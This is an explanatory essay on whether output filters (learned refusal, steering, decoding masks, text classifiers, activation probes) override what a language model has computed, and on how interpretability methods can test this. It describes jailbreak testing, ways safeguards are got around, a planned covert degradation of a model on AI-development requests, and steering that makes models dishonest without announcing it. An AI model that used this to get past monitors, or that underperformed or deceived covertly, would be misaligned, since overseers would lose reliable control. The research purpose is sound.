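# Output filters and the internal computation of language models: whether filters override what a model has computed, and how to tell

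## How a model's output is produced and where a filter can act

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these networks. A program picks one piece according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the network produces a marker that ends the answer. The companies that operate these models usually limit what they produce by training them to decline some requests and by running separate programs that can cut an answer short. An output filter is any mechanism that changes or blocks what a model would otherwise produce.

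One hypothesis about language models with output filters is that the network often contains useful content that a later filtering stage overrides. This means different things for different filters, because they act at different points in the computation. A program that withholds a finished answer leaves the computation behind that answer intact, while a change to the network's internal numbers halfway through may keep the answer from ever forming. Any test of the hypothesis therefore has to start with what the network computes, in what order, and how much of that computation is over when a given filter acts.

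### From the prompt to a probability

When a language model receives the prompt "The capital of France is", a small program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network then looks up a vector for each token, which in a large model is a list of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers, often several dozen, updates the vector at each token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The numbers the network computes at a given layer and position are called activations.

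Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture in which each layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts work by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the update at layer ℓ as

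h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. (They leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which for a fixed input mostly reweights the contributions.) Unrolling the two lines over all n layers gives

hₙ = h₀ + Σₖ [ Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ) ], with k running from 1 to n.

The final vector is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers have added to it. Layers cannot delete anything, so a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added only by adding roughly the opposite.

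Attention uses three projections of the residual stream, called queries, keys and values. The network takes the dot product of the query at one position with the key at another, divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension to keep the scores in range, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The position then receives the weighted sum of the values, projected back to the size of the residual stream. A layer runs many of these attention heads in parallel and adds their outputs. The MLP projects each position's vector into a much larger space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. Barez and colleagues write that attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. In the example, attention heads might carry information about "capital" and "France" to the last position, where MLPs add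 a vector that makes "Paris" more likely. The actual division of work varies with the model and the prompt, and it takes experiments to determine.

After the last layer, the network takes the dot product of the vector at the final position with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each result is that token's logit, its score as the next token. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum (for a fixed rescaling), with one term for each attention module and each MLP. This makes claims about internal overriding precise enough to test. For example, one layer can raise the logit of "Paris", and a later layer can lower it (suppression) or leave it unchanged and raise a rival token's logit above it (redirection).

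A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token v is exp(zᵥ) divided by the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 6 for "Paris", 3 for "the" and 2 for "Lyon", their probabilities would be about 94%, 5% and 2%. Operators often divide the logits by a constant called the temperature before applying softmax, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The program that runs the model then samples, which means it draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Sampling is done by ordinary code outside the network, and it keeps only the chosen token and discards the rest of the distribution.

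### What the next pass inherits

The program appends the sampled token to the text, and the network runs again to produce the next one. This second pass receives the new token and, through attention, has access to the earlier positions. It does not receive the old logits, so it has no direct record that "the" had a probability of 5% when it was sampled.

In these models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the keys and values at position 3 stay the same whatever text follows. They can therefore be stored in a key-value cache, and each new pass has to compute only the newest position. The keys and values at layer 20 are computed from the residual stream after layer 19, so they can carry information that the lower layers computed at that position, even if it did not appear in the sampled token. For example, if the middle layers had represented "Paris" but the sampled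 token was "the", later positions could still use the representation of "Paris".

The cache saves computation but holds no information that the model couldn't recompute from the text. With fixed weights and no tampering, processing the same text again would produce the same keys and values, apart from small numerical differences. The model uses the last layer's output to compute the logits and derives no keys or values from it. Content that first appears in that output therefore reaches later positions only if the sampled token expresses it; otherwise, it has to be recomputed there.

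### What training has fixed beforehand

The weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer does, stay fixed throughout this process. Developers set them in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights so that the network behaves like an assistant, typically by training it to imitate good answers and by scoring its attempts and reinforcing those that score well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the aim as an assistant whose behaviour aligns with the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution.

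Post-training is finished before users interact with the model. Its effects are spread through the same weights that encode grammar and geography, so there is no separate module that an engineer could remove. For research, developers sometimes keep a "helpful-only" version, trained to assist but not to avoid harm. Comparing the model with this version gives a rough idea of what the rest of the training did.

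### Four places for a filter

A filter can sit in the weights, in the conditions under which the network runs, between the logits and the sampled token, or outside the network altogether. The table follows that order.

| Kind of filter | What it reads | What it changes | What is complete when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned refusal | The prompt, as part of the network's ordinary computation | Activations and logits, through the trained weights | Training; within a pass no fixed point separates refusal from the rest |
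| Run-time change to prompt, weights or activations | Whatever triggers the change, such as a classifier's score | The input, the weights in use, or the residual stream at chosen layers | For a prompt or weight change made in advance, nothing of the answer; for an edit at layer ℓ, the layers up to that point and all earlier positions |
| Decoding mask | The logits and usually the text so far | The scores of forbidden tokens | Every layer at the current position |
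| Text classifier | The prompt, the output so far, or both | Whether text reaches the user and whether sampling goes on | Every pass that produced the output it reads |

Real products combine these safeguards. Anthropic's framework for classifying misuse of the Fable models lists classifiers alongside access controls, safety training of the model and offline monitoring. A user who gets a refusal may not know which layer produced it.

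**Learned refusal** occurs when a model's own trained weights lead it to decline a request. Anthropic's 2025 announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* gives the standard example, in which the company trains Claude to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons. The model generates such a refusal the same way it generates any other text. The network processes the prompt, the layers add their updates, and the final logits favour an opening such as "I can't help with that". No separate component receives a finished answer and rejects it, so learned refusal is a filter only by analogy.

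The trained network might still contain something that works like a filter, with some layers forming an answer and others overriding it with a refusal. Whether it does is an empirical question, and a difficult one. Researchers have found that adding a single vector to the residual stream can make a model more or less likely to refuse. But Barez and colleagues warn that a model may encode refusal in a complex way across many layers and components, so finding one direction that controls refusal does not show that it is the only or complete representation.

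**A run-time change** alters the conditions of the computation for a particular request. Anthropic planned to use several such changes at once in Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. According to the model's first system card, quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a link blog, they were meant to make the model less effective on requests about frontier language-model development, through prompt modification, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Users would not have seen any sign of the change. Anthropic later replaced the scheme with a visible switch to an Opus model and recorded this in the revised card.

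The three methods in that plan act at different points in the computation. Prompt modification changes the text before the network runs on it, so the network computes an answer to a different input and may never compute an answer to the original prompt. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the others unchanged. When the additional weights are active, they change the behavior of every layer they are applied to and every layer above. A steering vector is an activation edit, which is a change to the model's internal state while it runs. An operator adds the vector to the residual stream at some layer, which leaves the layers below unchanged and alters the input to the layers above. The edit also affects later tokens, because the model caches the keys and values from those upper layers.

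**A decoding mask** blocks some next tokens before the program samples one. Developers use masks mostly for routine purposes, such as ensuring that an answer is valid JSON, a data format with strict punctuation. The mask sets the logits of the blocked tokens to minus infinity, so softmax gives them a probability of zero and the probabilities of the remaining tokens rise in proportion to total 100%. If a mask blocks "Paris" in the example above, "the" rises from 5% to about 73% and "Lyon" from 2% to about 27%.

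By the time the mask is applied, every layer has finished computing at that position. The mask leaves the final residual stream unchanged, so it still favours "Paris", and anyone with access to the original logits could recover the 94% probability that the mask removed. For this single token, the filter clearly overrides the model, because the network strongly favoured one token and an external rule led to another being chosen. On the next pass, however, the network continues from the substitute, which it had rated unlikely.

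### Text classifiers in deployment

A text classifier is a separate system that reads the prompt or the output and can block it. The best-documented example in commercial use is Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard made of two language models fine-tuned to distinguish harmful text from harmless text. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had another model generate training examples of both. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content includes methods for purifying restricted chemicals.

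The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as it streams and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the system blocks the output and stops streaming. Because the classifier must score incomplete answers, Sharma and colleagues train it on every prefix of each example, using the label of the full example. Over the course of training, they shift from training on the score at each token to training on the highest score so far. This matches how the filter operates, because the system cannot reverse a decision to cut off an answer.

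This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In automated tests using prompts written to get round safeguards ("jailbreaks"), the guarded system blocked 95%, against 14% for the same model with only its safety training. The better-known result, that human testers spent over 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all the target questions, comes from an earlier prototype, not the system with the 0.38-point increase. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which was too much for it to be deployed.

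Sharma and colleagues also added the layers one at a time and tested them on a sample of the testers' prompts. A helpful-only model gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts. Safety training reduced this to about 14%, adding an input classifier to 2%, and adding an output classifier to 0.5%. The drop from 16% to 14% does not measure learned refusal in general, because the testers were already disguising their questions, which Sharma and colleagues suggest is why the starting figure was low. The results do show learned refusal and text classifiers acting separately, because on the same prompts the classifiers stopped answers that the network's own weights had not prevented.

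During the testing, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the text. Generation continued because the network's computation does not depend on the classifier's flag, which has an effect only when other software acts on it.

The operator can also replace the classifier without changing the model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) announced that the company had rewritten the constitution of its biology classifier and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. The company mentions no change to Fable 5 itself. From the outside, the model must have seemed more willing to discuss biology.

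### Filters that read activations

Checking every conversation with a second language model takes a lot of computation, much of which repeats what the protected model has already done in processing the same text. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried reusing that work, either by retraining only the last part of the model as a classifier or by attaching a linear probe. A linear probe multiplies each activation at a token position by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. It is a readout, a method that decodes information from activations without changing them.

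Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, applied the idea in a production-ready system. They first merged the two older classifiers into an "exchange" classifier, which checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model samples them. It reads each batch together with the prompt, because a phrase that looks harmless alone may look harmful next to the question. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they put a less compute-intensive stage in front of it. In the final design, that first stage is a linear probe on the protected model's activations at all layers. For a network with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, they calculate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small external model, with four billion weights, takes about 8 billion.

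The probe's training labels apply to whole exchanges, but it must score every token, including those in a harmless opening that turns harmful later. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss towards the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so that it is not penalised for rating a harmless opening as harmless. They also average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, because a single spike could otherwise block an answer. The resulting score is a smoothed running estimate of how likely the exchange is to contain harmful content. It does not decode what the model is about to write.

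In the production system, the probe scores all traffic and sends exchanges that score above a threshold to an external classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%.

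Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a general audience, presents this refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, with about 1% added computation. That comparison slightly overstates the new design's improvement in refusals. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older two-classifier system themselves, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, and their two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036%, less than the version with one. The probe did greatly reduce computation, to about an eighth of what the two-stage system used. It probably also made the system somewhat more robust, but the evidence is limited to small counts, with one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts with the probe and five in 569,000 without it.

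Cunningham and colleagues compared how the probe and two external classifiers of different sizes ranked about 7,000 exchanges from human testers. The probe's ranking agreed less with the larger classifier's than the two classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. The probe's mistakes were thus more independent, which is the finding most relevant to the internal state of models. As a result, combining the probe with an external classifier helped more than combining two external classifiers. On its own, the probe was nearly as good as the larger classifier at catching harmful exchanges, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

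The protected model's activations may hold information that a separate model reading the same text misses. Anthropic suggests this when it writes that the probe "appears to see things the external classifier can't, and vice versa", but the experiment does not quite establish it. The external classifiers are both fine-tuned language models of a similar kind, so they are likely to share blind spots. The probe differs from them in form as well as in what it reads, and a weighted sum over another model's activations might make unusual errors simply because it is a weighted sum. A linear probe on the activations of some other model that had read the same text would help separate the two explanations.

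Such a probe has a more basic limit as evidence about whether filters override what a model has computed. Anthropic describes activations that reflect something like a judgement of harm before the model has formulated a response. That judgement is about the request or the exchange so far, so the probe can fire on a dangerous question even if the model hasn't worked out any part of the answer.

Google DeepMind has reached a similar design for Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The forward pass has already produced the activations, so the only extra computation is running the probe. A score above the threshold triggers a mitigation in place of continued generation. Long prompts were the main difficulty, because averaging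 over them dilutes a short harmful passage. The probes that worked best on long prompts took the highest score over positions or short windows.

Kramár and colleagues also found that combining a probe with a language model gave a lower error rate than using either alone, though with wide error bars. They accept the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and use the language model only for scores in between, about 8% of cases in one configuration. These probes monitor only inputs, so any block happens before most of the answer exists and gives little evidence about what the model would have gone on to compute.

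### What a classifier leaves as it was

A probe gives a filter different information to read, but the system still has the same options. It can let the text through, stop it, or pass the request to another model as a fallback. For example, according to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. In Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic for cyber content, and a separate language-model classifier then decides together with the probe whether to block. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. The classifiers trigger so consistently on tests of cyber skill that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. With the safeguards off, the same weights produced 245 working exploits in 250 attempts on a test built around the Firefox browser.

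Fable's network had the skill, though its outputs alone could suggest otherwise. But a blocked request did not necessarily have a finished exploit behind it, because how much the network had produced depends on when the filter fired. If the filter blocked the prompt, the network may never have started on an exploit.

Suppose an output classifier stops an answer at its sixtieth token. For each of those sixty tokens, the network has already computed the residual stream and the logits used for sampling. The classifier's decision determines whether the program samples a sixty-first token and what the user sees. It may also determine what text the model processes next, and so influence later activations. But a text classifier cannot change the activations that produced the text it reads.

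## What it means for a filter to override a computation

A text classifier that cuts off an answer has not necessarily overridden anything useful, because the network may have been partway through a wrong answer or a refusal of its own. The hypothesis that filters override useful content combines five claims:

1. The content is present in the network's activations.
2. The network would have used it to produce an answer.
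3. A filter acts after the content has formed.
4. Without the filter, the content would have reached the text.
5. It would have been useful there.

All five claims have to hold. If a text classifier blocks an answer, the operator can check most of them by reading the withheld text. When a model has learned to refuse, there is no withheld text, so each claim needs evidence from inside the network.

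### An explicit statement of the idea

Clark (2026) states a version of the hypothesis in an appendix to *AntiPaSTO*, a preprint on steering language models. The method trains small changes to the weight matrices that write to the residual stream. Coefficients of +1 and −1 push the activations in opposite directions along an axis such as honesty. Clark reports that models prompted to pretend to be dishonest often refuse or comment on the role, whereas steered models behave dishonestly without announcing it. Clark suggests that steering acts on representations before they reach "output filters", but calls this a clue rather than a finding and writes that it is unknown whether the method changes the model's planning or bypasses suppression of its output.

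Clark attributes these filters to safety-focused post-training, which would make them part of the model's weights and therefore a kind of learned refusal. The dispute is over whether they form a separate stage at all.

The measurements give the idea limited support. On OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, Clark scored answers to moral dilemmas by their log-odds. On honesty questions, steering moved the score from −0.2 to 0.6, while prompts to be honest and to be dishonest both gave −0.4. But steering also moved scores on the control questions, which it should not have affected. The score rose from −0.3 to 0.7 on mathematics and from 1.4 to 3.0 on arbitrary preferences, both larger shifts than the one on honesty. Steering may therefore be changing the model's answers in general.

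The difference between prompting and steering also has a simpler explanation. Safety training teaches models to decline requests to be dishonest, but a steered model receives no such request, so it has nothing to refuse. This would be true whether the network computes refusal in its early or late layers.

Clark also compared checkpoints from successive stages of OLMo's training. In the branch with explicit safety training, a score for successful steering fell from 1.8 to 0.3, which Clark attributes to the training installing filters. However, the base model, which had no safety training, scored 0.0. If filters were the main obstacle, it should have been the easiest to steer. Clark suggests that it may have scored low because it can't follow instructions.

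The method assumes part of the hypothesis. It trains in a subspace chosen partly to contain "suppressed" activity, which middle layers write to the residual stream and later layers do not read. Clark describes this as content that the model computed and then discarded. But it might also be intermediate results that the network erases once it has used them, like the carried digit in long addition. Replacing the subspace with a random one reduced the steering score from 21.4 to 8.3 on a small Gemma model. However, the original subspace combines three ingredients, so this doesn't show that the suppressed activity caused the difference.

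In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) are similarly cautious about the wider group of explanations in which safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its representations. They treat these explanations as unsettled hypotheses about particular models and interventions.

### What would establish each claim

**Presence** has to mean more than being recoverable in principle. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a network's representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. Processing the sentence cannot add information about the property, and it loses none as long as, roughly, different sentences get different representations. Likewise, the prompt "What is 37 × 43?" determines the answer 1,591, so in this sense the answer is present before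 the first layer runs. A powerful enough probe could recover it by doing the multiplication itself.

A useful test therefore limits the probe's complexity and compares its performance with a baseline. *Conditional probing* (2021) proposes measuring how much usable information a representation adds to the baseline. For example, a researcher could train one simple probe on the vectors that enter the first layer and another on those vectors plus activations from layer 20. If the second probe performed better, that would suggest that the intervening layers had made the answer easier to read.

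Even then, the probe may be detecting the prompt's own wording, because an instruction not to mention something has to identify what it forbids. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), linear probes recovered forbidden concepts with an average AUC of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under the prohibition, recoverability peaked at around layers 1 to 4 and then declined, whereas it stayed high when the prompt mentioned the concept directly. The paper suggests that reading the instruction makes the concept briefly accessible and that later layers then weaken it. Even if this is suppression of the concept, it isn't suppression of an answer. Detecting an overridden answer requires probing for something the prompt doesn't supply, such as "Paris" rather than "France" when the forbidden question is about the capital of France.

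**Use** is a separate matter, because information can sit in the activations without affecting the output. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a philosophical account of representation in neural networks, turns this into a counterfactual. The network uses the information if reducing it in an activation vector, and leaving the vector otherwise unchanged, makes the output worse. Since nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the information, Harding requires the intervention to make every plausible probe less certain:

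H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every successful probe g in the plausible set.

Here h is the activation vector, a is the intervention and H is the entropy of the probe's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. Harding suggests limiting the set to linear probes no larger than necessary.

This test can give the wrong result when applied directly to a refusal. If a filter has kept an answer out of the text, removing the answer from the activations may not change the text, and the test would count the answer as unused. The test can also make the opposite error, because facts about why a chemical is dangerous may trigger the refusal, so the network uses them but not to answer. A better test would find a pattern of activations that carries the answer when the model answers similar prompts, then look for that pattern when it refuses.

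Harding defines use relative to a task, which helps to keep these cases apart. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that including the task in the definition makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory. That is a reasonable objection to a general theory of representation, but for the override hypothesis it matters a great deal whether the network uses information to answer or to refuse.

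The order of computation is also uncertain in learned refusal. A network might compute the refusal from the wording of the request before it computes any of the answer, or it might compute both in the same layers. Showing that the model ends up refusing doesn't distinguish these cases from an override. Evidence of an override would have to identify when support for the answer rises and which later components reduce it or increase support for refusing. It would also have to show that whatever triggers the refusal causes those components to act this way.

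Removing a filter does not always release the content, because another safeguard may still block it. If an answer does appear, the intervention may have put it there. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, discuss a similar problem. They think most practitioners assume that a model can do a task if it does so reliably under some set of conditions. Their counterexample is a prompt that tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the correct sum without adding the numbers. A strong enough steering vector could likewise produce an answer that the network had never computed.

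Harding and Sharadin propose instead, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". On this view, a jailbreak changes how someone elicits a capability without changing the capability itself. But the override hypothesis is about what happened in a particular run. A successful jailbreak shows that the weights can produce an answer from the jailbreak prompt, but not that the network had started computing the answer when it refused the original prompt. A more convincing experiment would keep the prompt the same and remove only the filter. It should recover answers to many questions and fail on those whose answers the model could not know.

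**Usefulness** is easy to overestimate if we study only cases in which the lost answer was right. Later layers may also replace a bad early guess with a good answer. A fair test would compare early candidates with final outputs on all questions, including those where later layers corrected the early guess. For blocked content, it also matters who would find it useful. Operators block a working exploit because it would be useful to the attacker who asks for it.

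### Four outcomes in one token

If the model's answer doesn't reach the user, at least four different things could have happened:

- **Discarding:** a system withholds finished text, leaving the computation that produced it unchanged.
- **Suppression:** the network forms an answer, and later computation lowers the answer's own support.
- **Redirection:** the answer keeps its support, but later computation raises another continuation above it.
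- **Non-computation:** the network never forms the answer, so there is nothing to override.

To illustrate the differences, suppose a model's vocabulary has only three tokens: A, the first token of an answer; R, the first token of a refusal; and B, an unrelated token. In suppression and redirection, their logits before the last layer are 4, 1 and 0. If the last layer changed nothing, A would have a probability of 0.936. Suppression subtracts 6 from A's logit, and redirection adds 6 to R's. In non-computation, A's logit was never above −2.

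| Case | Final logits of A, R, B | Probability of A | Probability of R | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change, or discarding later | 4, 1, 0 | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| Suppression | −2, 1, 0 | 0.035 | 0.705 | 0.259 |
| Redirection | 4, 7, 0 | 0.047 | 0.952 | 0.001 |
| Non-computation | −2, 1, 0 | 0.035 | 0.705 | 0.259 |

The final distribution doesn't determine how the network arrived at it. Suppression and non-computation give exactly the same probabilities, so sampling the next token, however many times, can't show whether A had earlier been the most likely token. Redirection gives different probabilities in this example, but suppression could produce those too. If the logits had been 10, 7 and 0 before the last layer, subtracting 6 from A would also have produced 4, 7 and 0.

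The example includes an unrelated token because softmax depends only on differences between logits. Adding 6 to R has the same effect on the probabilities as subtracting 6 from both A and B, so claims about raising or lowering a logit need a reference point. A's logit relative to B falls from 4 to −2 under suppression and stays at 4 under redirection.

The choice of measure matters for the same reason. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, study why language models miscount the letters in words. They use two measures:

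- the logit difference, which is the correct token's logit minus the average logit of its two likeliest rivals;
- the probability gap, which is the probability of the model's predicted token minus that of the correct token.

If A is the correct answer, the logit difference starts at 3.5 and falls to −2.5 under suppression and 0.5 under redirection. Redirection doesn't change A's own logit, but the difference still falls because R is one of the rivals. The probability gap is 0.67 under suppression and 0.90 under redirection. Datta and colleagues use this gap to quantify suppression, but here it is larger under redirection, where nothing has lowered A's logit. The gap measures by how much the correct answer has lost, and explaining why it lost requires looking at the individual logits across the layers.

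A decoding mask that blocked A would change the probabilities much as suppression does, but the network's own logits would remain 4, 1 and 0.

### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

Suppression is easier to separate from non-computation when there is a comparison case with certainly nothing to suppress. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, point out that no independent record exists of what a model knows. The ideal comparison would be a model trained from scratch on text that excludes a topic, but training one is usually too expensive, so they ask about invented entities instead. Their questions come from TOFU, a benchmark about authors whom its creators made up for the purpose. All ten models they tested scored 0% on these questions.

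They compared 100 questions about the invented authors with 96 about Harry Potter. For each question, they took the average activation vector at one layer and subtracted the vector for a paraphrase with the identifying names removed. The difference approximates what the specific subject adds. They then grouped the difference vectors into batches and compared the batches' average directions. On a scale where 0 means the directions line up and 1 means they are perpendicular, the scores for the invented authors were higher in all ten models, by 0.69 on average.

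This is good evidence that the measure separates a familiar subject from an invented one, but weaker evidence about individual answers. A model may know a lot about Harry Potter and still not know the answer to a particular question. When Peleg and colleagues trained models to forget a topic, more scattered directions were associated with less recovery of the topic through examples in the prompt (rank correlation −0.51). For other ways of recovering the topic, whether the relationship was positive or negative depended on the method.

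Knowledge in the weights is also different from an answer formed in a particular run. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which steering or prompting can elicit, from absent ones, which require training. A model can fail to compute an answer whether the capability is latent or absent. For example, a model cannot recall the books of an invented author it has never encountered, and a model that could write a program may refuse before starting on it.

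Cyberey and Evans (2025) found that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, skipped their written reasoning on more than 60% of politically sensitive prompts. Clark cites this as independent evidence that steering can get beneath a filter. But if the models skipped the reasoning, they probably never computed what it would have worked out. Steering that restores the reasoning would then start a computation rather than uncover a finished one.

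### When a refusal runs over many tokens

The example with A, R and B covers only one position, but a refusal can span a hundred. Once the program samples R, the next pass has to continue a refusal, and the start of an answer no longer fits there. The answer's logit would probably be low even if nothing were suppressing it. A refusal can therefore involve redirection at its first position and non-computation at later ones.

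How much the redirection overrode depends on the answer's length. If the answer is "Paris", a high logit for that token means the network had computed nearly the whole answer, but if the answer is a long program, a high logit for its first token shows only that the model was likely to begin one. The network may also have represented some of what would follow, but that needs separate evidence. Removing the filter at the first token would let the model start the program, and the network would still have to compute the rest.

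Because outputs are sampled, suppressing an answer doesn't always prevent it. In the example, A keeps a probability of 0.035 under suppression, so about one run in 28 would still begin with the answer. The model might then continue the answer or switch to a refusal a few words later. A claim that the model refuses a prompt is therefore a claim about many possible texts, and even within one text, tokens at different positions can be produced in different ways.

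Content may also influence a text without appearing in it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) discusses models that write out reasoning for an answer already in the prompt. It argues that if the prompt also tells the model not to reveal the answer, the model is likely to keep a representation of the answer to check whether each new token reveals it. This would bias the whole text towards the answer.

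The argument relies on an analogy with people who think more about a white bear when told not to. It also concerns an answer supplied in the prompt, so it doesn't show that models that refuse a question work out the answer themselves. But if the paper is right, a filter could keep an answer's words out of the text without stopping the answer from influencing that text, so it would be only partly accurate to call the answer "overridden".

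### When the later stage is part of the decision

Later layers change the logits of every token, including tokens that have nothing to do with safety. If one candidate leads at layer 20 and another leads at the end, the layers in between have lowered the first or raised the second. Counting every such change as a filter would make the hypothesis trivially true. Datta and colleagues describe the process as "competitive decoding", in which correct and incorrect candidates coexist and the network reweights them. In their letter-counting experiments, late components often lower the correct answer. This fits the definition of suppression above, but the network may simply be bad at choosing between candidates.

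What counts as part of the model is partly a convention. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that turns tokens into logits, and treat sampling, inserted prompts and content filters as background conditions. On this convention, a text classifier or decoding mask is outside the model and can override it, while learned refusal is one part of the model affecting another. They also suggest that anything held fixed across all evaluations can count as part of the model. A tester who can only reach a model through its classifier might then count the classifier as part of the model, and would no longer describe its effect as an override, even though the system is the same.

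A more informative test is what the later computation responds to and what happens when it is removed. Suppose a few late components make the answers to questions about weapons less likely and have little effect on other answers. If removing them restores the answers about weapons and leaves the model's other abilities intact, it makes sense to call them a filter. If removing them also damages the model's arithmetic and grammar, they are part of how it produces answers in general.

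*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a case where suppression seems to be part of answering well. It examines a stage of training when models do worse than chance because they favour a name repeated in the prompt. This harmful copying develops before mature suppression does. Replacing the attention heads responsible for the copying improves performance when it is lowest.

The experiments also show how easily a readout can mislead. At the low point of a model with 160 million parameters, a linear direction in the activations carried information about the duplication. Removing this direction made accuracy worse, and stronger removal did more damage, which is evidence against the direction causing the error. In a fully trained model, the repeated name could look like an answer that later computation had overridden, and turning off the suppression would probably bring back the copying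 error.

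## Reading an internal state, and what a reading leaves open

When a model refuses to name the capital of France, the refusal doesn't show whether the network represented "Paris" before refusing. Finding out requires a readout of the network's activations. Some readouts turn an activation into scores for vocabulary tokens, some fit a classifier to labelled activations, and the newest use a language model to describe an activation in words. All of them make errors, and some of these errors can be mistaken for an overridden answer.

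### Treating a middle layer as the last one

The simplest readout is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The network normally computes its logits as

logits = Norm(hₗ + everything the later layers add) W_U

where Norm is the final rescaling and W_U, the unembedding matrix, holds the stored vector for each token. The logit lens leaves out the later layers:

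LogitLens(hₗ) = Norm(hₗ) W_U

Repeating this at every layer gives a series of token rankings. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, these rankings converge fairly steadily on the final prediction. In the earlier example with tokens A, R and B, a logit lens applied just before the last layer would give the answer token A a probability of 0.936. We should expect a reading like this when a filter overrides the model's answer.

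However, the later layers may add nearly the same thing on almost every prompt, and the lens leaves this out. Suppose they always lower the logit of "the" by 3. If a middle layer has logits of 5 for "the" and 4 for "Paris", the later layers will put "Paris" first, but the lens ranks "the" first. Anyone comparing the layers would see "the" ranked first and then fall below "Paris", and might call this suppression.

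The bias can be large. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, averaged the lens's probability for each token over a body of text and compared it with the model's own average. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits (KL divergence, where 0 means identical). By comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. A sensible control is to track the same token's probability across unrelated prompts. If the probability of "Paris" falls in the late layers whatever the question, its fall on a refused question can't be attributed to the refusal.

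The logit lens barely works on some model families. Belrose and colleagues show a GPT-Neo example with no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models, the lens's top token in more than half the layers is often the token the model has just read. A missing "Paris" would mean little in such models. The lens should first pass a test on questions the model does answer. If "Paris" doesn't appear in the intermediate layers when the model answers correctly, its absence there during a refusal is no evidence that the model didn't compute the answer.

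Belrose and colleagues' own method, the tuned lens, adds a learned translator for each layer:

TunedLensₗ(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

The vector bₗ stands in for what the later layers add on average. Different layers can represent the same feature in different directions, and the matrix Aₗ corrects for this. To train the translator, researchers run the frozen model on ordinary text and adjust Aₗ and bₗ to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final one. The training target is the model's own output rather than the correct answer, so training doesn't reward the translator for learning facts that the model lacks.

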